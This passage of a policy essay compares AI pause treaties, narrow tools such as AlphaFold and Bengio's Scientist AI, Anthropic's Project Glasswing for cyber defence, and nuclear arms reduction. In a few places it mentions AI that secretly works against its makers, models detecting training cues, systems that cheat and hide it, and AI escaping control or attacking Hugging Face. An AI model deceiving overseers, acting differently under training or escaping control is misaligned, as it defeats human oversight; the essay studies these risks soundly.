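The remaining 1.5% is the main worry. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government training AI in secret on those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The equipment that would restrict installed chips to running existing models also needs more engineering work.

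### When training gets cheaper

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three a year. If that continued, a training run at the MIRI limit would, after a little over four years, produce a model as capable as one that takes 100 times as much computing power to train today. Over the same period, the hidden 1.5% of chips would become as useful for training as all the chips that existed at the start. A single invention can also bring years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold.

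This is why the MIRI draft restricts research. If the bans reduced the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.2, the hundredfold gain would take 25 years. There is little evidence on whether bans could slow research that much. Nuclear secrecy covers materials and facilities that are hard to hide, whereas an algorithm can fit in a short message.

Under Plan A, most progress is meant to come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, but research would be public. One reader of the group's announcement objected that the plan did too little to stop someone from finding and publishing a far more efficient method. He wanted American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories, and criminal penalties for spreading advanced results. Another pointed out that both governments would then know the method and could each use it secretly. Kokotajlo replied that limits on what researchers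 may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if they gained political support and the harm could be reduced.

Training limits could also become less effective. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that developers may get better results by using more computing power each time a model runs, which training limits don't restrict. Monitoring how chips are used would catch some of this if the rules covered it.

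### How long a deal could last

Plan A aims for a decade, mainly on the assumption that any treaty will eventually collapse. Astral Codex Ten cites the American–Russian START agreements on nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. As a crude illustration, a treaty with a constant yearly chance of failure and an average life of 30 years has a 72% chance of lasting ten years and a 37% chance of lasting thirty, so a halt that needed thirty years would probably fail first.

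AI 2040 treats a complete pause, which it calls Plan S, as a serious alternative that might even be better than its own plan. It warns, with some uncertainty, that a well-run pause could collapse within about a decade into another dangerous race. Which plan is better depends on how useful expert-level AI would be for alignment research. Ten years might be enough if the AI helped a lot, but if it secretly worked against its makers, the governments would have built up computing power and dangerous models for nothing.

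One person who worked on the scenario would avoid part of that gamble by sharply restricting the supply of computing power instead of building more data centres. He thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. It would also leave less hardware available if the race resumed, but it would sacrifice the growth that is supposed to make Plan A attractive to governments.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could fail. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the halt and building superintelligence themselves. The draft keeps existing chips as a compromise. Destroying them would give the world a decade or more to react to a violation, but would be much harder to agree on.

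### The US–China dialogue

After Trump's September meeting with Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calling it the "AI Dialogue". The names differ because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general.

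On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned against illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Harack considers this kind of promise the hardest to check.

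The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods resemble the confidence-building steps that Scher and colleagues would take first. Neither requires a government to declare its chips or limit its training runs. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together. American restrictions on chip sales to China also remain in dispute. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

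Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Like ChinaTalk, he expects the American rules to slow both countries. They would also give American negotiators something to offer, but Congress would have to pass them over the objections of the president, who would conduct the negotiations.

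## Narrow AI in place of general AI: from AlphaFold to Scientist AI

Plan A and the MIRI draft treaty would both let people go on building narrow AI, so how much people would give up under either agreement depends on how much narrow systems can do. Some advocates of restraint think narrow systems can do nearly everything that matters. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build AI that does not act on its own. In Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he says people don't need AI agents to get the rewards of AI.

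Narrow systems such as AlphaFold are safer than general AI because they lack breadth. Bengio's design, Scientist AI, would keep the breadth but remove goals and independent action.

### Aguirre's criterion

The physicist Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the Statement on Superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine a high degree of all three, and he wants governments to keep them from being built. He calls the rest "Tool AI" and wants people to build it, taking more care with systems that have two of the properties.

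| Properties | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One only | Go-playing program, bidding bot, small language model | Easiest to exempt from strict liability |
| Autonomy and intelligence | Self-driving car | Existing regulation, no added liability |
| Autonomy and generality | Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | Ordinary liability for fault |
| Generality and intelligence | Capable system that only answers questions | Ordinary liability for fault |
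| All three | Full general AI | Strict liability, then licensing or prohibition |

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product does even if nobody can prove carelessness. Aguirre would hold every company involved liable for the whole harm and, in some cases, hold executives personally or criminally responsible. A developer could avoid this regime with a safety case showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. He also proposes hard caps of 10^27 FLOP on the computing behind any AI output and 10^20 FLOP per second on running speed. The first cap is a thousand times higher than the MIRI draft's training limit, so it would allow far larger general models.

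In the essay's chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre claims that tools can deliver "(almost) everything humanity wants". He argues that the world already has a lot of human scientific talent, and that better tools would help those people more safely than a data centre full of artificial geniuses would. He also cites the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of strong growth by themselves.

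Aguirre concedes that cures will take longer and calls this "a real cost". He still thinks waiting is better, because if general AI has benefits that tools can't provide, "almost everyone" will still be there to enjoy them later. That is true of a short wait, but at Bostrom's figure of 62 million deaths a year, about 600 million people would die during a ten-year wait.

### What AlphaFold predicts

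AlphaFold is the best test of Aguirre's claim because it has no general ability, yet it solved the problem of predicting protein shapes, which had occupied biologists for 50 years. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does and where a drug could attach. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years.

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind unveiled in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together across these proteins, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with what it has learned about protein geometry, then outputs the position of each atom and a confidence score for each part of the chain.

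DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. An early version of the network then predicted structures for about 350,000 other sequences, and the team added these predictions to the training data but gave less weight to the uncertain parts. The system learned nothing about people, and its only output is a structure, so it has no means of pursuing a goal.

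The main evidence of AlphaFold's accuracy is a blind contest in 2020, in which entrants predicted structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best method's was 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold has predicted 200 million structures, but parts of them are uncertain. In the predictions DeepMind published for nearly all human proteins in 2021, only 58% of the amino acids had positions predicted with confidence. Many of the others belong to stretches that have no fixed shape.

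AlphaFold also needed little computing power. A footnote in *Engineering the future* puts it at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, which looks too low. DeepMind reported using 128 processor cores for about eleven days, enough for at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP, and GPT-4 probably took around 2 × 10^25, so the true fraction is closer to one in a few thousand. Both estimates are below the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft would start monitoring, so AlphaFold 2 would have been legal under the strictest proposal in the previous section.

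### From a structure to a medicine

The clearest gains have come at the start of drug and vaccine research. Matthew Higgins's group at Oxford had spent years trying to get a clear picture of a malaria protein that could be the basis of a vaccine. Combining AlphaFold's prediction with their own measurements gave them the structure and showed which parts a vaccine should include. In 2023, researchers at Insilico Medicine and their collaborators used a predicted structure to look for a molecule that would bind to a protein involved in liver cancer. They found a first weak candidate within 30 days of choosing the target, after making only seven compounds. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs.

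A protein's structure is still only a small part of what a drug developer needs to know. The developer must also find out whether blocking the protein will help patients, whether the molecule will reach the right tissue and whether it will damage the liver. Around nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, mostly because they don't work or aren't safe enough. In January 2025, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, hoped that his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of the year. The company missed that date, and at the start of 2026 no regulator had approved an AI-designed drug.

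Rentosertib, a treatment for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further than most drugs designed with AI. Insilico used one AI system to choose the target protein and another to design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for safety studies in about 18 months. Human testing began in 2021, and the results of a 71-patient trial appeared in 2025. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was mainly designed to test safety, and with about 18 patients in each group, the difference could shrink in a larger study.

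If finding a drug takes five years and trials and approval take seven, cutting the first stage to 18 months shortens the whole process from 12 years to eight and a half. Even instant discovery would save only another year and a half. To do much better, AI would have to predict which drugs will fail, or give regulators reason to accept less human testing. The time that trials and approval take would also limit what general AI could add, unless it could model the body accurately enough to replace much of the testing.

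### A narrow system with a measured benefit

Breast screening offers stronger evidence, because researchers have measured what happened to patients. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the highest-risk scans, and one read the others.

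Results published in 2025 showed 29% more cancers detected at screening in the AI group, with 44% less reading work. Some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which often means the previous scan missed something. In January 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was small enough to be chance, but the result was good evidence that the AI had not made screening worse.

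The trial took almost five years to reach that result after enrolling its first patient, even though the product was software and needed no new chemistry. The trial has not yet shown that the software reduces deaths among women.

### Scientist AI: prediction without goals

Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to answer questions of every kind. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible, no goals, and almost no way to act. One part proposes theories to explain the observed data, and the other uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

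Current language models learn to continue text that people wrote in pursuit of goals, sometimes dishonestly. Developers then reward the models for answers that users approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing both influences.

First, they would rewrite the training data so that "the drug works" becomes "this company wrote, on this date, that the drug works". The system then has to explain why the company wrote it, perhaps because the drug works or perhaps because the company wanted to sell it. It assigns a probability to each explanation and updates these probabilities using direct evidence such as trial measurements. Someone who asks whether the drug works then gets the probability that it does, instead of an imitation of what people usually write about it.

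Second, the developers would never use the consequences of an answer as a training signal. The system may predict that its own forecast of a bank failure would start a panic, but training must not favour versions of the system whose forecasts lead to any particular outcome. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. Before releasing an answer, separate code has the system estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

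Their safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous system:

chance of a dangerous system ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous systems at any level of training error, if the systems are drawn at random before training. *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply the share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous system would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a catastrophe would require many wrong answers that fit together, and *C* to be small because training does not reward those answers.

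The whole argument depends on those two expectations, and nobody has measured either number. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built on top of the system. Bengio and colleagues accept that the system might have knowledge it cannot put into words, but they argue that a hidden aim would still have to show up as coordinated errors. If they are right, more computing power would make the system safer, because it would bring the answers closer to the single correct set of probabilities.

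### What LawZero has built

LawZero has published more theory than software. The 2026 paper gives requirements for rewriting the training data but no finished algorithm for doing it. LawZero's research page also describes an experiment in which language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters detected when researchers had altered their internal activity, and could often identify the altered sentence perfectly. This matters for safety because a model might use such cues to tell that it is in training, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

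According to The Logic, LawZero raised an initial $30 million and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia was donating computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale.

In January, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution. Late in the year he said in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers"* that after the attack on Hugging Face he expected things to go wrong sooner. LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals, beginning with a demonstration that a different kind of training can avoid producing systems that cheat and hide it. Bengio also wants companies to stop building ever more capable systems, which suggests he doesn't expect Scientist AI to be ready in time without a slowdown.

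### Why tools may lose to agents

The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known case against this approach in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He gave two reasons to expect agents to displace systems that only predict or advise.

One problem is economic, because a tool waits for a person to read its advice and act on it. An AI that needs one second for each step of a thousand-step job finishes in about 17 minutes, but the job takes about 17 hours if a person spends a minute approving each step. Companies that remove the person will undercut those that don't, especially in fields such as trading where speed decides who wins.

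Gwern's other reason, which would hold even if nobody cared about speed, is that an agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on. These choices make it better at learning and eventually better at prediction, so a developer who wants the best possible predictor would end up training an agent.

Events since 2016 have mostly supported Gwern's argument. The AI companies made large gains by training their models as agents, rewarding sequences of actions that solve a problem. Time reports that the best score on a standard test of real software engineering tasks rose from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% that December.

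Aguirre answers the economic argument by proposing to change the incentives. If the makers of highly capable agents had to pay for all the harm their agents caused, a slower tool might be the cheaper product. This works only where the law applies, and an American waiting period has the same weakness. In reply to the argument about learning, Bengio and colleagues maintain that a system that only estimates probabilities can also work out which experiment would best distinguish between rival theories, so science doesn't need an agent trained by reward to choose experiments.

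Gwern's economic argument is weakest in medicine, since a faster decision-maker saves little time when patients need 12 weeks to respond to a drug. It is much stronger in software and AI research, where an experiment can finish overnight and commercial competition is concentrated.

A tool can also easily be turned into an agent after it has been built. Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could ask Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could run that loop. They would rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent this, so the developer would have to tightly control who can use the system. They also hope to use Scientist AI to check the actions of other companies' agents and block any harmful actions. It might have to be about as capable as those agents to recognise a well-disguised plan.

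### How narrow is narrow?

Aguirre acknowledges that the boundaries of his three properties are blurry. A self-driving car has one job, but doing it reliably takes broad knowledge of the world. Developers can also use half their computing budget on a general model and the other half on making it superhuman in one field. He adds that increasing any one property a lot tends to increase the other two.

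Computing power doesn't separate the categories well either. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale trained a protein model, ESM3, with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. ESM3 is about as specialised as AlphaFold, but it would have exceeded the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so it would have needed an exception. Inspectors would have to examine training data and outputs as well as chips.

Narrow systems can also be dangerous without any autonomy. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed a drug-design model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and turning a design into a usable weapon takes much more work. Still, an exemption for all narrow, passive systems would have covered this model.

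Aguirre says in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the makers of the genome model Evo 2 did with viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. This protection is weak for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a user can train it further on the missing data. Screening orders for synthetic DNA adds a barrier later in the process.

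These objections mean that narrowness protects mainly against loss of control. A system like AlphaFold won't deceive its developers or resist shutdown, but people can still misuse a system that designs proteins or chemicals.

### General models in mathematics and science

Improvements in general models are a newer problem for Aguirre's claim. In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, a general DeepMind model reached gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit, working from the problems in ordinary language. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its general models had solved open problems in mathematics.

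Biology shows signs of the same change. In a 2025 test of practical virology questions, OpenAI's general model o3 answered 44% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities. Also in 2025, a research assistant that Google had built from its general models took two days to propose an explanation of how certain bacterial genes spread between species. A team at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same explanation and had not yet published it, though one of their earlier papers contained part of the idea.

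This evidence counts against narrow AI as a full replacement, but less against Aguirre's scheme, which allows capable general systems that only answer questions. A mathematician can ask for a proof and check it without giving the model an email account or a budget. A computer can check a formally written proof even if nobody trusts the system that produced it. A laboratory has no similarly quick way to check a proposed drug, so it would have to rely much more on the honesty of the system advising it.

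General models have not made specialised ones obsolete. Google's AI research assistant, for example, can use AlphaFold to predict protein structures. Scientists benefit from both, but a narrow tool with no autonomy can become part of a highly autonomous agent. A regulator who exempted the tool would still need to control agents that use it.

### Benefits still out of reach

Narrow AI systems already predict most stable protein shapes, do much of the early search for drug candidates, and handle part of the routine reading of medical scans. But no medicine designed by AI has yet been approved, and nothing these systems have done comes near the large slowing of ageing that, in Bostrom's models, would justify a much longer wait for superintelligence.

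Narrow AI's effect on extinction risk is harder to see. Faster vaccine design would reduce the harm from pandemics, but the same knowledge can help an attacker, and no one has measured which effect is larger. Narrow AI also offers little against the "unforeseen" dangers in Ord's list. A trustworthy general predictor could look for dangers that people had missed, so Scientist AI would be worth more than another AlphaFold if LawZero can make it work.

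## Protection first: giving cyber-capable AI to defenders before others

Advocates of narrow AI want to change which technologies people build. Governments and companies can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protection is in place before the danger. In 2026 AI companies tried this with models that find security flaws in software.

### Changing the order of arrival

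Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the idea under the name differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He thought some people would get around bans on anything with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence which technologies came first. In biology, for example, he wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors and to delay weapons. He called advances that help attack and defence equally "neutral", unless a responsible country makes them.

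Superintelligence was on his list of technologies to speed up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help against other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, while having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He assumed that superintelligence would be about as dangerous whenever it arrived, but dropped this assumption in his later timing models. Differential development therefore favours caution about AI only if waiting makes AI safer.

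Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea for research funders and regulators, taking low-emission technology as their precedent. There are three ways to change the order of arrival:

- Slow the dangerous technology. A government can limit new coal plants, and an AI company can withhold a model.
- Speed up a protective technology. Engineers can build sea walls, or AI tools that repair software.
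- Speed up a substitute that gives the same benefit with less danger. Solar power can replace coal, and programmers can rewrite old software in languages that prevent common memory errors.

All three require someone to predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. They present the method as a way to generate options, not as a complete policy. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), makes the same argument under a new name.

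Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for a political version of this idea in his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his position d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority, because he thinks such an authority is often dangerous itself.

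Buterin is a leading advocate of defensive technology, but in *d/acc* (2025) he keeps a pause on AI in reserve. He is answering the criticism he found most compelling, which came from AI safety researchers. They argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, speeding up good technologies is not enough and someone must also slow the bad ones. Buterin would first rely on legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over during a catastrophic attack. If that seemed too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working without weekly authorisation from three international bodies, which could only authorise all the chips together.

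### Who received the models

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to steal data or take control of a computer, and a patch is a change that removes it. In early April 2026 Anthropic had a general model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was far better than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities and showing how an attacker could use them. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners.

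Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In September, OpenAI similarly restricted the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra while giving selected defenders access.

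According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real and 62% were as severe as claimed.

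By October the number of verified flaws had reached at least 129,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The record on repairs is much weaker. Anthropic keeps a public count of the open-source flaws it has reported. The May figures below come from a copy posted at the time by Openwall (2026), a computer security site, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The last two rows are calculated from those counts.

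| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The actual patch rate is probably somewhat higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

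The maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic says that they take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and that some asked the company to slow its reports down. Some reports also aren't worth their time. According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck also counted 1,654 duplicates among Anthropic's 37,966 findings.

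Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, while Anthropic's dashboard shows 629. Outsiders can't easily settle such differences. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic says that details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. This is true, but withholding them also leaves the company as the main judge of its own programme.

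Companies that own their code have done much better at patching. In three weeks, customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. Microsoft has shipped more than 5,100 security fixes this year, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Administrators then have to test and install these fixes. Buterin's proposal to make the owners of hacked equipment liable would give them a stronger reason to install fixes promptly, but it would not give volunteers more time to write them.

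### How long the head start lasted

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By September, five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI had Astra, a model whose cyber functions it wanted to restrict. If Astra is comparable, Anthropic's partners had such a model to themselves for those five months. Defenders kept their advantage after that because OpenAI also limited access. They will lose it when some developer releases an equally capable model without effective safeguards, or when attackers build or steal one.

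In November Google reported that at least one group of attackers no longer needs a person to turn a newly released patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). A patch shows where the flaw was, so anyone who delays installing it becomes easier to attack, and AI has shortened the time users have to install it.

Others may also find a flaw that defenders have found but not yet fixed. The developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, have several times seen a second researcher independently find a flaw that AI had already found. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. If each fix takes two weeks, five months is plenty of time to fix one flaw but not to work through a queue of thousands.

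The queue of vulnerabilities may be less dangerous than its length suggests. Hackaday notes that of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued this year, only about 200 are on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Some of Glasswing's findings may therefore have little protective value. But these counts miss attacks that nobody has noticed. Help Net Security reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix appeared.

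### Protection that came from frontier models

Glasswing is a problem for anyone who hopes to get AI's protection without building general AI, because the most capable defensive tool was a general frontier model, not a narrow one like AlphaFold. A ban on new frontier models in 2025 would have blocked its development.

Two months before Glasswing began, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argued for building such systems in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They argue that a shortage of skilled attackers protected most organisations for years. Criminals either chose a few valuable targets or used crude automated attacks on many. AI agents remove that limit by tailoring attacks to thousands of targets at low cost, and attackers can profit even if almost every attempt fails.

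Suppose, for illustration, that a successful attack on a small firm earns a criminal $5,000. If each attempt takes $20,000 of skilled work, the firm is safe because attacking it would lose money. If an AI agent makes each attempt for $20 and succeeds once in a hundred tries, an attempt earns $50 on average, $30 more than it costs.

Zhuo and colleagues then argue that AI developers' safeguards cannot stop this. Companies can filter training data, train a model to refuse and limit who has an account, but these measures fail once attackers run their own copy of a model. Models also leak, and other developers can reproduce them. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need AI that can attack, so they can find weaknesses before attackers do. They would confine this AI to isolated test networks, record everything it does and use the results to train separate agents that can only detect and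 repair flaws. They would release those agents widely.

They argue that partial automation already changes the economics, even if AI progress stalls or criminals find AI too unreliable. Events have supported this argument. Their claim that agents trained to discover new vulnerabilities were still "underexplored" became outdated within months.

Their argument supports an option between racing and abstaining, in which a developer builds a capable model, gives it to defenders and withholds it from everyone else. One company can do this alone, without a treaty, although the protection shrinks as rivals catch up. The weakness is that restricting access to one model does nothing to slow the development of the next, so a company could run Glasswing and race at the same time.

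The backlog of unfixed flaws is a better guide to how fast the next model should come. While AI finds flaws several times faster than maintainers fix them, a model that finds even more would help defenders little and could help attackers a great deal. Cyber defence is therefore a weak reason to hurry, and a waiting period would give maintainers time to catch up on the flaws that existing models have already found. Neither Plan A nor the MIRI draft treaty would take those models away.

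This would change if stronger models could also write reliable patches and check them. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, offers paying customers AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. If AI could review the patches too, defenders would have more reason to want the next model soon.

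Glasswing also falls short of Buterin's ideal, because one company, Anthropic, chooses whom to protect. Anthropic had invited about 200 organisations by June, though it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October it widened access for vetted security teams. A small hospital or water company without an invitation still benefits when its suppliers fix their products, if it installs the fixes.

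### When defence can win

One software fix can protect every copy of a program. In October a researcher showed that an Indian company that issues certificates confirming websites' identities had generated secret keys so badly that anyone could work them out. Hackaday reports that Google's Chrome browser blocked the affected certificates within two hours, and Mozilla within three. Other devices will take far longer to update. Some old equipment no longer receives patches, so its owners have to replace it.

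Speed helps only if defenders fix nearly everything that matters. Suppose they have patched a share *f* of the flaws in a system, and an attacker finds *k* flaws at random. The chance that at least one still works is

1 − *f*^*k*.

If 90% of the flaws are patched, an attacker who finds ten has a 65% chance that at least one is still usable. If 99% are patched, the chance falls to about 10%. Defenders also have other protections, such as a second login step or a separate network for important machines, so one flaw is often not enough. They can therefore succeed without patching every flaw, but they need to patch far more than the 12% in Anthropic's count.

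Better software security would also reduce some of the transition risk. An AI that escaped its developers' control, or a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over fewer computers. Better security may not help much against a superintelligence, because it might find flaws that every earlier model had missed.

Biological attacks are much harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because defenders can't send immunity to a new pathogen over the internet. Researchers have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make billions of doses, and health workers have to give them to people one at a time while the disease spreads. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against, and so they doubt that defensive acceleration can cope with widely available AI.

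Software defenders can also learn from attacks, since most victims recover. Bostrom warned in 2002 that with some technologies, a single failure could leave no chance to learn from it. If a pathogen spreads faster than vaccines can be made and distributed, protection has to be in place beforehand and work against pathogens no one has identified yet, as clean indoor air does.

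## Lowering the chance of nuclear war

No country has a dependable defence against a large missile attack, and trying to build one can alarm its rivals. In May 2026, Russia and China declared that an American plan for interceptors on the ground and in space threatened strategic stability, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026). Such a shield would work best against the few missiles a rival had left after the shield's owner struck first, so the rival may read it as preparation for an attack. Governments have had more success with holding fewer weapons and making a mistaken launch less likely, which are simpler methods and don't depend on general AI.

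### How the arsenals shrank

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, estimates that the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83%, from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026. The United States and Russia own 86% of the remaining warheads.

Treaties account for part of the reduction in nuclear weapons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 in total. START, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, and its successor New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit on deployed long-range warheads to 1,550. These treaties covered missiles, bombers and the warheads on them, but did not require either side to dismantle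 warheads in storage. The two governments dismantled tens of thousands of warheads mainly because the Cold War had ended. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, long before the recent agreements that officials tend to credit.

Some of the fastest steps needed no treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up more than 3,000 long-range warheads, and the United States helped pay to scrap the missiles and bombers. In return, Ukraine received assurances about its borders. Russia broke them in 2014 and again in 2022, which gives other countries a reason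 to doubt such assurances if they are asked to disarm.

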